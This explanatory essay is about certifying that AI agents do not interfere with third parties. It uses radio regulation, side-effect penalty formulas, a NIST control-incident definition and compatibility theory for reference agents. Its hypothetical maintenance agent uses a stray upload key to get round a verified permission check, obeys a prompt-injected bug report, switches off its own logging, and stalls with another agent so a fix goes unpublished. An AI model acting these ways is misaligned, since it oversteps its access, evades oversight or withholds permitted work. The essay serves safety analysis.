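# Certifying that an AI agent does not interfere with others: design specifications and observed behaviour

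## What a certificate of non-interference claims

A certificate of non-interference is a certifier's statement that an AI agent will not harm or obstruct the people, software and other agents around it, or will do so only within a stated limit and under stated conditions. Governments and industries already certify aircraft, lifts and radios in roughly this way. One party specifies what the product must and must not do, another checks it, and the people around it rely on the result without repeating the check. AI agents are harder to certify this way than those products.

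An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, usually through tools or physical controls. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) describe how agents are usually built today. A program called a harness connects a language model with fixed weights to a general-purpose computer. The model receives a context containing the original request and the results of everything the agent has done since, then issues a command to run a program on the computer. The harness adds the output to the context, and this repeats until the agent stops. An agent can send a message or delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot affects the world only through the person who reads its answer.

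The "others" are all the parties and systems that such actions can affect, and many of them have no dealings with the agent's owner. Franco and Gershenson give the example of Alice and Bob, who agree that a program is safe because neither notices any effect, while the program harms Eve. A certificate matters most to Eve, who did not choose the agent and may not know that it exists. Some of the others are also agents, built by firms that keep their designs secret. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point to California, where as many as 26 companies hold permits to test automated vehicles on the same public roads.

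### A maintenance agent and its neighbours

In a hypothetical example, a company (the operator) uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent reads bug reports, edits code, updates the outside packages that the code depends on, runs the tests and publishes new versions of the operator's own packages. No human approves each change before it goes out.

The agent's tools are a command line on an isolated machine, a client for the operator's code repositories, and a client for a package registry, where developers publish software components for others to download. The agent may read and write all of the operator's repositories. It may download anything from the registry, but its upload key works only for the operator's packages. The isolated machine can connect only to the repositories and the registry.

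The neighbours include the operator's own programmers, who work in the same repositories, and the staff who run the registry. More distant neighbours include strangers whose software depends on the operator's packages, and other companies' agents that do similar work on the same registry. The agent can interfere with all of them without exceeding its permissions. It can overwrite a programmer's unfinished work, publish a faulty version that breaks a stranger's product, or send so many download requests that the registry slows down for everybody. Two such agents, each harmless alone, might keep answering each other's releases with new releases until someone notices. According to *Controlling interactions with other systems*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York, developers should look for this kind of problem because unsafe behaviour can emerge between systems that are each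 safe on their own.

### How radio equipment does it

Radio offers a familiar model, because every device that emits radio energy shares the air with others. In the United States, Part 15 of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for unlicensed devices, from cordless telephones to home computers. The online edition, the eCFR, defines harmful interference as an emission that endangers a safety service or "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" an authorised radio service.

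A laboratory cannot directly measure whether a device will interfere with others, because that depends on who is using a receiver nearby. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore limits the strength of the field the device emits, which a laboratory can measure. Under the eCFR's *Radiated emission limits*, a home computer may produce a field of at most 100 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 metres, for frequencies from 30 to 88 megahertz. Testers use an open site or a calibrated equivalent. They set the controls accessible to the consumer to maximise emissions and attach representative accessories, though the FCC does not ask them to try every combination. To convert between distances at these frequencies, they assume that field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a receiver 30 metres away would get about 10 microvolts per metre. A receiver on the same desk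 gets far more, so the limit in effect relies on a guess about how far away the neighbours' receivers are.

The FCC tells manufacturers that the limits "will not prevent harmful interference under all circumstances", so it also requires operators to act when interference occurs. Even if the device passed the test, its operator must switch it off once an FCC representative gives notice that it is causing harmful interference, and must leave it off until somebody has corrected the cause.

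The eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* lets some manufacturers declare conformity based on their own measurements, while others need a certificate from a recognised body that examines the test data. Either way, the approval extends only to later units identical to the tested sample, allowing for normal variation in mass production. The eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* requires no filing for a change that does not affect emissions. If new software takes a transmitter outside its approved frequencies, modulation or power, the manufacturer must submit new test results and may not load the software until the authorities accept the change.

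A certifier of the maintenance agent could copy much of this: a limit that a laboratory can check beforehand, an approval tied to the tested version, and a duty to stop when the agent does harm anyway. Other parts carry over badly. A radio emits much the same field whoever lives next door, whereas the agent chooses its actions after reading what its neighbours have written. Testers can turn a radio's few knobs to their worst setting, but they can't try every sentence that might appear in a bug report. The usual Part 15 label also requires the device to accept interference from others, even when it causes undesired operation. That is reasonable for a cordless telephone, where noise mostly just annoys the owner. But an agent that receives a malicious instruction may pass the harm on to others, so its certifier has to consider its inputs as well as its actions.

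### Two inferences, each with a gap

An agent's specification is the written statement of what it must and must not do. Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether the agent meets that specification. Li and colleagues observe that most such procedures examine a product in isolation. Even where a standard deals with products that affect one another, such as small power sources that feed a shared electricity grid, laboratories assess each unit separately against common conditions, and no formal guarantee covers the resulting grid.

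A certifier can use either design evidence or behavioural evidence to infer that an agent will not interfere with others. Design evidence comes from proofs about the agent's construction or from inspection of it, including its permissions and the checks around it. A proof covers a model of the system, and the running system can differ from that model. Behavioural evidence consists of records of what the agent did in tests or in use. Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, and the agent will receive others in use.

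Engineers have long known about both gaps. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main methods of checking such systems. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a logical description of the system can reach, so it can establish that a forbidden state never occurs. The description necessarily leaves things out, however, so the paper calls for validating the results against the real environment. (Some tools analyse the program code instead, which narrows the gap but makes the analysis slower and more complex.) Testing needs no description because it runs the real system. It can show that the system sometimes behaves well, but it cannot rule out bad behaviour.

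Suppose engineers correctly prove that the maintenance agent's registry client rejects every upload to a package outside the operator's account. The agent then finds a contractor's forgotten upload key in a configuration file and uses it from the command line, bypassing the client. The proof still holds because it covers only the client, but the contractor has lost control of a package. Or suppose the agent has handled 500 bug reports in a laboratory without interfering with anyone. That record is weak evidence of how it will handle report 501 if the registry is partly broken and each failed upload could prompt the agent to try again.

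The certificate needs an operating envelope, the range of inputs, tools and surroundings for which it is valid. For the maintenance agent, this would name at least the version of the language model, the tools and keys, the registry and the kinds of task. The agent could still leave this envelope once deployed. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a deployed system monitor its own position relative to its certified bounds. It would hold a description of how its parts should perform and detect, for instance, that a sensor that should report 20 times a second now reports 10 times. They also say that a certificate legally means the system counts as "safe enough" and the risk of deploying it is acceptable, not that the system is guaranteed to be safe.

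### Why learned agents make both inferences harder

The maintenance agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from a given context, lies in the numerical weights of a language model. No programmer wrote this policy, and it has no line of code that decides when to publish, as an ordinary update script would. Inspectors can read the harness, the permission checks and the code of the tools, but they cannot read the policy in the same way.

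Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can take any agent of this general construction, together with a given input, and always decide correctly whether the agent will run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that runs some other program first and requests the dangerous one only if the first finishes. An algorithm that could always predict this agent's behaviour could also decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, which is known to be impossible. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable, though intractable in general. The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out a method that works for every agent but does not rule out a proof about a particular agent, especially one that its builders kept simple for that purpose.

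Variation between runs weakens behavioural evidence. Language models usually draw each next word-piece at random from a set of likely ones, so the same bug report can lead the maintenance agent to different actions in different runs. Franco and Gershenson treat the random draws as extra input. On this view, a tester who runs each bug report once has tried only one of that input's many possible values. If the agent damages a neighbour in one run out of a thousand, it will get through a hundred independent runs without an incident about nine times in ten.

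Updates undermine both kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues note that a single over-the-air update can change two million vehicles overnight. The maintenance agent may also change without any action by its operator, because the model's developer may replace the model behind the same name or the registry may alter its client. The radio rules cope with new software because engineers can usually say whether a given change affects the emissions. It is much less clear which changes to a language model or its instructions a certifier could safely approve as irrelevant to the model's conduct.

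Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues attribute much of the general difficulty to three assumptions that current certification often makes: that the possible hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they stay the same for the life of the system. There is little reason to believe any of these assumptions holds for an agent that reads free text and works through other people's changing software.

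### What the regulator has to supply

In the same 2020 framework, Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, which they call a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Much therefore depends on how the regulations are worded. They think existing standards suit human readers, who fill the gaps with common sense. A regulator of autonomous systems would have to state which rules the system must obey, what overall behaviour should emerge, and what would count as bad, including things nobody has written down because any human operator would know never to do them.

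To be usable, it would also have to state the minimum work the system must do, alongside the maximum harm it may cause. A maintenance agent that never publishes anything would fully satisfy a specification made up only of prohibitions, because it would never break a stranger's software. Similarly, an air traffic control system can prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

Fisher and colleagues suggest finding the missing requirements by studying how the people who now do the job get their licences, and what the examiners take for granted. This works well for pilots but helps less with software maintenance, where people rarely need a licence. There, the certifier would have to start from the registry's terms of use, the operator's working rules and programmers' unwritten conventions.

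The framework also divides an autonomous system into three layers. A reactions layer responds immediately to the environment, a rules layer applies explicit rules in normal situations, and a principles layer decides when an abnormal situation justifies breaking a rule, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. For the maintenance agent, retrying a failed download belongs to the reactions layer, and "publish only after the tests pass" belongs to the rules layer. The principles layer would decide whether to publish anyway because a security hole is already exposing thousands of users. But one language model may make all of these decisions, with no internal boundary between the layers for an inspector to find. Builders can partly restore the boundary by moving rules out of the model and into the harness, where ordinary code enforces them. Judgements of principle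 are harder to move, and in 2020 the authors knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer.

Of their seven example systems, the personal assistant is closest to today's software agents. They rated its scope for autonomy high, its decision making very complex, its potential for harm low to medium, and the existing regulation low. The harm rating looks too low for an agent that publishes code to strangers. The safeguard they recommended still fits an agent like this. It is software that monitors the assistant as it runs and blocks, for example, a payment above a set amount. A similar monitor could hold back an upload from the maintenance agent.

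The certifier's work on that agent falls into seven steps:

1. Define interference precisely enough that two inspectors with the same records would reach the same verdict, and state the baseline against which they measure it.
2. Choose the reference agents, which are published agents against which every candidate runs, and set the pass mark.
3. Examine the design: the keys, the isolated machine, the checks in the harness, and any proofs about them.
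4. Run the tests and count the failures, with enough repetitions to allow for variation between runs.
5. Change the inputs, to learn whether good conduct survives bug reports and registry conditions outside the standard set.
6. Compare the results with what tested agents have done when they reached real systems.
7. Issue the certificate with its operating envelope, and decide which later changes to the model, the tools or the registry will end it.

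## Defining interference so that it can be checked

Two inspectors could read the same registry logs, agree that another company's downloads slowed down while the maintenance agent was running, and still disagree about whether that was interference or ordinary sharing. To settle such disagreements, the certifier has to write down beforehand whom the certificate protects, which effects count, what the inspectors compare those effects with, and how large an effect is acceptable.

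For the maintenance agent, the protected parties would be most, but not all, of the other users of the repositories and the registry. A client that floods the registry with spam packages also loses capacity when the agent downloads something, but the agent should not have to give way to it. A workable rule is to protect anyone who uses the registry within its published terms.

The effects have to leave a trace that both inspectors can find, such as refused requests, overwritten commits, or builds that fail after an update. This excludes some real harm, since a stranger who quietly gives up on a package after two bad releases won't appear in any log. The FCC accepted a similar loss when it limited field strength.

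### The same fifty requests, three verdicts

The choice of comparison, or baseline, is less obvious and can reverse the verdict. Suppose the registry serves 100 requests a minute and another client needs 60 of them. The agent uses 50, and the client gets whatever is left, which is also 50. Three baselines are plausible:

| Baseline | Requests it uses | Client would get | Client gets beside the agent | Verdict |
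|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent at all | 0 | 60 | 50 | Loss of 10 |
| A published reference agent | 45 | 55 | 50 | Loss of 5 |
| The human process the agent replaced | 55 | 45 | 50 | Gain of 5 |

The agent behaves identically in every row. If the certificate allows a loss of at most 5 requests a minute, the agent fails against the first baseline and passes against the other two.

Comparing the agent with no agent shows whether the operator's decision to use one has left the client worse off. This is a harsh pass mark, because any agent that uses more than 40 requests causes the client a loss and so fails, even though the client has no better claim to the registry than the operator. An operator would naturally prefer a comparison with the human process, but that favours operators whose earlier process was wasteful. A company whose old scripts used 80 requests a minute could replace them with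 an agent that uses 75 and call it an improvement.

A reference agent gives every candidate the same comparison, and another laboratory can repeat it. However, the result depends on how greedy the reference agent is, and it does not measure the client's total loss. I expect a sensible certificate to base the pass mark on the reference agent and to print beside it the client's loss compared with having no agent.

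Sometimes the owner of a shared resource has already decided who is entitled to what. If the registry guaranteed each client 50 requests a minute, the agent would have taken nothing from anyone, and the inspectors could stop there. Few shared resources have terms this clear. For example, there is no quota for how often a company may release a new version that its users then have to test.

If the baseline moves, small permitted losses can add up to a large one. Suppose the certifier compares each new agent with the registry as it stood just before that agent arrived, and allows each one to reduce the client's requests by 5. The first agent uses 45 requests, which leaves the client with 55. The second uses 5 and leaves 50. If each later agent also uses 5, the twelfth leaves the client with none, although every agent passed. To prevent this, the certifier has to fix the baseline at one date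 or limit the combined loss from all certified agents.

The allowed loss should come with a time window, preferably one short enough to match the most time-sensitive client. An agent that saturates the registry for 30 seconds and then rests for 30 still averages 50 requests a minute. A client that downloads packages overnight would hardly notice, but one that checks for security warnings every ten seconds would be unable to make about half its checks on time. The loss can also be stated as a delay. A job of 60 requests takes 72 seconds instead of 60 if the client gets only 50 requests a minute, and a certifier can at least ask real clients whether that matters to them.

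### Formulas from research on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, also had to define interference. They wanted to train agents to finish a task without disturbing things the reward doesn't cover. Their formulas subtract a penalty for side effects or add a bonus for avoiding them. A certifier can use the same formulas as candidate measures of interference.

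Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world. Let $R(x;s)$ be the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the world is already in $s$, and it shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed to get there. The penalty compares the actual state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

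$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states. Only losses count, because the maximum discards any state that has become easier to reach.

The paper also shows how the choice of baseline changes the agent's incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to undo other people's changes, so a maintenance agent might restore a file that a programmer deliberately deleted. If the baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The paper recommends a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

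The stepwise baseline also misses some interference. If the maintenance agent opens temporary access for a release and then leaves it open, it incurs no further penalty, because doing nothing at each later step also leaves the access open. Reachability can understate reversible harm. Suppose the agent publishes a faulty version that it could withdraw in two steps, and each step multiplies reachability by 0.99. The reachability of the world with the good version falls only from 1 to about 0.98, even though the fault may keep a stranger's product down all day.

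In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues ask whether the agent could still do other jobs after the present one. The agent receives a bonus at the end of its task. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\min\big(V_i(s),\,V_i(s')\big)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $V_i$ measures how quickly the agent could complete it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The baseline $s'$ is the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced by then. Taking the minimum means the agent earns nothing for preserving options that would have disappeared anyway, which removes its reason to stop other people from using things up. The measure still depends on the agent's own abilities. If the maintenance agent revoked a programmer's access to the repositories, it could carry out every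 future task as well as before and would collect the full bonus.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, avoids listing states or tasks. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

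$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, so this baseline is stepwise too. The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses, to discourage the agent from gathering power. Taking the contractor's forgotten upload key would raise several of these values and so incur a penalty, as a certifier would want. But repairing a fault that slowed the registry for everyone might also incur one. Using 50 requests in a minute barely changes the agent's own future prospects, so the penalty is close to zero even though the client has lost 10.

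These three measures use the agent's options as a stand-in for everyone's. This often works for physical damage, because a broken vase is broken for everybody, but it works badly for a shared resource, where one party's loss can be another's gain.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure the others directly. On the last step of the task, the agent's reward becomes

$$\alpha_1 r+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s_T)$$

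where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s_T$ is the final state, and each $V$ is a possible account of how well another party can go on to do from there, weighted by its probability $P(V)$. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent cares about its own task and about the others, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. This basic form has no baseline, so it rewards the agent for helping as well as for doing no harm.

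Averaging also lets help for one party offset harm to another. If an action gives one client 20 more requests and a second client loses 10, the average change is a gain of 5, which hides the second client's loss. One fix is to cap each party's value at its starting level, so that gains don't count. The average change is then a loss of 5. But the cap makes the starting state the baseline again, which makes it hard to tell the agent's effects from everyone else's.

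The original experiments used small artificial worlds in which a program could compute or learn the necessary values. Two papers from 2025 extend the ideas. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and ranks low impact above the assigned task but below deference to humans. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes an objective that rewards an agent for people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals, with extra weight on the people least able to do so. To compute it, the agent needs a model of the world that includes how people behave, and nobody has such a model of a package registry and its users.

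A certifier can borrow from *Be Considerate* without one, because it only has to measure a few named neighbours doing named jobs. Let $B_j$ be how much neighbour $j$ gets done under the baseline and $G_j$ how much it gets done beside the agent. The agent meets the limit $L$ if

$$\max_j\,(B_j-G_j)\le L$$

Because the formula takes the maximum over neighbours, one neighbour's gain cannot offset another's loss. In the registry example there is one neighbour, $G_j$ is 50, and $B_j$ is 60, 55 or 45. If the neighbours include both download clients and programmers, their jobs need to be measured in common units or given separate limits. The formula is crude, but two inspectors can compute it from the same log.

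### Harmless and useless

An agent that never acts satisfies this limit, just as it satisfies a list of prohibitions. The certifier can detect such an agent by testing it alone and counting finished jobs. Agents that stall only because they defer to each other are harder to detect. Suppose two companies' agents maintain packages that depend on each other, and each follows the rule "never publish while a neighbour has an unpublished change that your release could break". A security fix requires changes to both packages. Each agent prepares its half, sees that the other has an unpublished change, and waits. Neither breaks anything or exceeds its share of requests, but the security hole stays open. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem, because each would publish promptly if the other were absent.

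Each added prohibition gives an agent another reason to wait. A rule against waiting too long helps, but it has to specify what the agent may do when time runs out, so it is no longer a prohibition. The specification needs to require a minimum amount of work, for instance that the agent correctly resolves 80 of 100 standard bug reports within a day, both alone and alongside other agents. Li and colleagues include such failures in a formal set of unacceptable outcomes. A certifier needs this set before choosing reference agents.

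"Doing nothing" needs a definition too, because several of the baselines depend on it. If the maintenance agent stops halfway through a release, it may leave one package updated and the package that relies on it broken. For this agent, the safe default is probably to finish or reverse the current release and then stop.

### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the United States government published its own definition for a related purpose, in a set of voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the practices with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order requires that term in official communications.

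The central term is "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, that are meant to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a "near-miss". The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

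An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a bug report. They also treat the actions of a model with a deliberately built backdoor as instructed.

The definition therefore differs from interference in both directions. The table applies it to the maintenance agent, taking each action as significant:

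| What happens | Control incident? | Interference? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a contractor's upload key and, unprompted, overwrites the contractor's package | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker's bug report tells it to do the same, and it does | No | Yes |
| The operator orders it to slow a competitor's downloads | No | Yes |
| It publishes a faulty version after following every rule, and a stranger's product fails | No | Yes |
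| It switches off its own logging, and nobody outside is affected | Yes | No |

The fourth row is a little uncertain, because "implicit policies" could be read to include a ban on faulty releases. But under that reading, the definition would count every faulty release as a loss of control.

### Who is missing from it

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and he thinks the real number is probably above 80. About half of the incidents, he says, reached an outside party. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but none of the affected organisations was doing either at the time. He also objects that leaving out prompt injection and backdoors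 creates a blind spot for the companies affected by agents' actions.

His company is a security vendor, and the higher figure comes from his own tally. His complaint is also slightly overstated, since the practices do tell developers to notify third parties whose systems an agent compromised. But I think he is right that third parties have no say over what counts as an incident, since a duty to notify them doesn't give them one. The contractor loses the same package in both of the first two rows.

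The causes are still worth separating. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look similar. After a prompt injection, an investigator looks for the attacker and the channel through which the text arrived. If the agent acted on its own, the investigator looks at its training, its instructions and the gap in its controls. A developer measuring how often its models exceed their task would also get a misleading rate if it included cases where an outsider was steering.

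The scope was also deliberate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as aiming the guidance particularly at agents that are not yet deployed and that run with reduced safeguards. In slides presented in May 2026, NIST already planned a separate workstream on misuse and malfunction, scoped by harm, particularly to national security and public safety. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a second part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That part may eventually define the third party.

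Separating the causes is harder in practice than in theory. According to an article sponsored by the identity-security firm BeyondTrust and summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident happens. The investigator has a set of credentials, their permissions and a log of actions.

Even a complete log is sometimes not enough to determine whether an action was a control incident. Suppose a bug report reads "The contractor's package has the same fault, please fix that one as well", and the agent does so with the contractor's key. If an honest user wrote the sentence, neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so it could be a control incident. If an attacker wrote it, the action counts as instructed under the agencies' rule. The agent reads the same words and does the same thing in both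 cases, so the classification depends on the writer's motives, which the log would not show.

### Recording the effect first

A certificate meant for third parties should define interference by its effect and record the cause separately, because third parties can observe the effect but rarely the cause. Defining interference by cause would also give the developer a reason to blame hidden instructions for every failure, if doing so kept the failure off the agent's record.

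Definitions of this kind already exist. According to SecurityWeek, CISA defined an AI incident for an earlier exercise as one that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected with it, whoever was responsible. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's definitions suit a certifier better, because an agent can exhaust a neighbouring system's resources or wrongly edit a package without a security breach.

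The hazard category also covers the last row of the first control-incident comparison, where an agent switches off its own logging. The agent has not yet interfered with anyone, but a certifier should not ignore what it did.

The short incident record that Eurasia Review proposes would be enough to document the cause. It lists the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond the assignment, how this was detected and contained, and any effect on third parties. It separates observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent, so an inspector could leave the guess blank and still decide whether the agent had exceeded its limit.

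Developers may object that this is unfair because a sufficiently clever attacker could make almost any agent fail. The certifier can partly answer this objection by stating in the operating envelope which kinds of hostile text the certificate covers. A successful attack outside the envelope then doesn't show that the certifier misjudged the agent. Any interference the attack causes still counts as interference, and the operator still has to stop the agent, as the operator of an interfering radio would have to stop transmitting.

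## Choosing the reference agents and the pass mark

One way to certify the maintenance agent is to run it beside a published reference agent and check that nothing goes wrong. Passing this test would not guarantee that the agent is safe with other agents that pass. Li and colleagues show that two agents can each be safe with the reference and still be unsafe with each other. The test's advantage is that developers could run it privately, without showing their designs to competitors or even knowing who the competitors are.

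### Points on a plane

In their simplest example, each agent is a point on a plane and takes no actions. A group of points is safe if no two are more than a fixed distance apart, say 10 metres. The regulator publishes one reference point, and each developer then places a point without knowing where the others will go. Any point within 10 metres of the reference is safe with it, but two developers could choose points on opposite sides of the reference, up to 20 metres apart.

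A developer who wants to be safe with everyone else who passes has to put its point exactly on the reference. If it chooses any other position, some point on the far side of the reference will pass the test and be more than 10 metres from the developer's point. So with a single reference, the regulator can admit either a disc of points that may clash with each other or only copies of the reference.

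More reference points help. The effect is easiest to check along a line, with positions in metres:

| References at | Safe with every reference | Also safe with everyone else who is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 only |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Each new reference makes the simple test harder to pass. It also keeps the passing points closer together, which makes it easier to be safe with all of them. With references at 0 and 10, the two ranges are the same, so the simple test is enough.

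Maintenance agents could clash in the same way over release notices. Suppose each agent warns its neighbours before a release that will force them to change their code. The reference agent gives 24 hours' notice and needs 6 hours to adapt. Agent X gives 7 hours' notice and adapts in 2. Agent Y gives 30 hours' notice and adapts in 20. Both work with the reference. But if Y's packages depend on X's, X's release arrives 13 hours before Y is ready, and neither developer could have learned this by testing against the reference.

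### Compatible sets and conventions

The general theory starts from an arena, which has four parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent space | $\Pi$ | Every design that somebody might submit |
| Outcomes | $\mathcal{O}$ | Everything the logs could record |
| Outcome generator | $\Phi$ | The laboratory set-up, which takes a list of agents and returns the outcomes they can produce |
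| Unacceptable outcomes | $\mathcal{U}$ | A neighbour's loss above the limit, or too little work done |

An arrangement is an ordered list of agents, with repeats allowed. The order matters because depending on a neighbour's package is different from supplying it, and the repeats matter because several operators may run the same product. A set of designs $F$ is a compatible set if

$$\Phi(a)\cap\mathcal{U}=\varnothing\quad\text{for every arrangement } a \text{ of members of } F$$

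This is very demanding, because it covers lists of every length. If a registry serves 100 requests a minute and each agent uses 45, it can serve two copies but not a third. Taken literally, the requirement means that an agent that uses a fixed amount of a limited resource isn't compatible even with itself. A certifier would have to cap the number of agents in the laboratory set-up and state the cap in the operating envelope. Testing only pairs would be too lax, though, because some harms need several agents or several ingredients at once. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the latter for capabilities.

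The seed is the set of reference agents that the regulator publishes, and it must be compatible. An agent is seed-compatible if adding it to the seed alone leaves the set compatible. A maximal compatible set is a compatible set that contains the seed and would become incompatible if any other design were added. An agent is future-proof if it can join any compatible set that contains the seed without making that set incompatible.

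Li and colleagues suggest thinking of each maximal compatible set as a convention, like driving on the left or on the right. In the release example, a convention is a number of hours $T$, with everyone giving at least $T$ hours' notice and needing at most $T$ hours to adapt. The reference agent fits every convention from 6 to 24 hours. X fits only those from 2 to 7, and Y only those from 20 to 30.

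### The union and the intersection

By the paper's first theorem, the seed-compatible agents are exactly the agents that belong to at least one maximal compatible set. An agent that works with the seed forms a compatible set with it, and one can keep adding designs to that set until no more can be added without making it incompatible. The result is a maximal compatible set that contains the agent. For infinite agent spaces, the proof needs Zorn's lemma, a standard tool, to guarantee that this process ends. Conversely, any member of a maximal compatible set works with the seed, because removing members from a compatible set never makes it incompatible.

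The simple test is therefore sound only if there is exactly one maximal compatible set. If there are two, each contains an agent that is incompatible with the other set, and the test passes both agents.

By the second theorem, an agent is future-proof exactly when it belongs to every maximal compatible set. A future-proof agent can join any compatible group containing the seed, including each maximal compatible set. No agent outside a maximal compatible set can join it, so the future-proof agent must already be a member. Conversely, an agent that belongs to every maximal compatible set can join any compatible group containing the seed, because that group is contained in some maximal compatible set, which also includes the agent.

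In the release example, the intersection contains the agents that give at least 24 hours' notice and adapt within 6 hours. Any two of them are compatible, although nobody has tested them together. The paper calls this intersection the closure of the seed.

The second theorem also explains the odd result on the line, where adding references admitted more future-proof points. A new reference rules out every convention it doesn't fit, so an agent has to fit fewer conventions to be future-proof, and more agents qualify. Suppose the regulator adds a reference agent that gives 12 hours' notice and takes 12 hours to adapt. The only convention left is $T=12$. An agent that gives 12 hours' notice and adapts in 10 now qualifies, though it would have failed before. X and Y now fail even the simple test.

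For a fixed agent space, a future-proof agent stays future-proof when the regulator adds references. A regulator that doesn't yet know which convention it wants can therefore publish one reference, certify the few agents that fit every convention, and choose one later without withdrawing those agents' certificates.

### Cars that brake differently

Li and colleagues apply the theory to cars following one another in a single lane. The cars have the same speed $v_0$ and gap $g_0$, but they differ in how hard they brake, $b$, and how long they take to react, $\tau$. A simulator makes the leading car stop in an emergency and records the smallest gap between each car and the one in front, where a negative gap means a collision.

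The following numbers are invented. The speed is 20 metres per second, the gap is 20 metres, and no car can brake harder than 10 m/s². A car's stopping distance, including the distance it covers before it reacts, is

$$h(b,\tau)=v_0\tau+\frac{v_0^2}{2b}$$

The reference car brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.5 seconds, so it needs 10 metres to react and 40 to brake. The table compares it with three candidates:

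| Car | Braking (m/s²) | Reaction (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Smallest gap when it follows the reference (m) | Smallest gap when the reference follows it (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 5 | 0.95 | 59 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 0.4 | 48 | 12 | 10 |

All three candidates pass with the reference. Each can also follow a copy of itself, with 14 metres to spare for A, 1 for B and 12 for C.

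If B follows A, A stops 30.8 metres after it starts to brake. With the 20-metre gap, B has 50.8 metres in which to stop but needs 59, so it overruns by about 8 metres. Testing each car against the reference didn't reveal this problem because the reference stops quickly enough to avoid hitting A and brakes gently enough for B to stop behind it.

For this arena, the paper gives an exact formula for the closure. A car is future-proof if

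$$b\le B\quad\text{and}\quad h(b,\tau)\le\max\left(H,\;g_0+\frac{v_0^2}{2b_{\lim}}\right)$$

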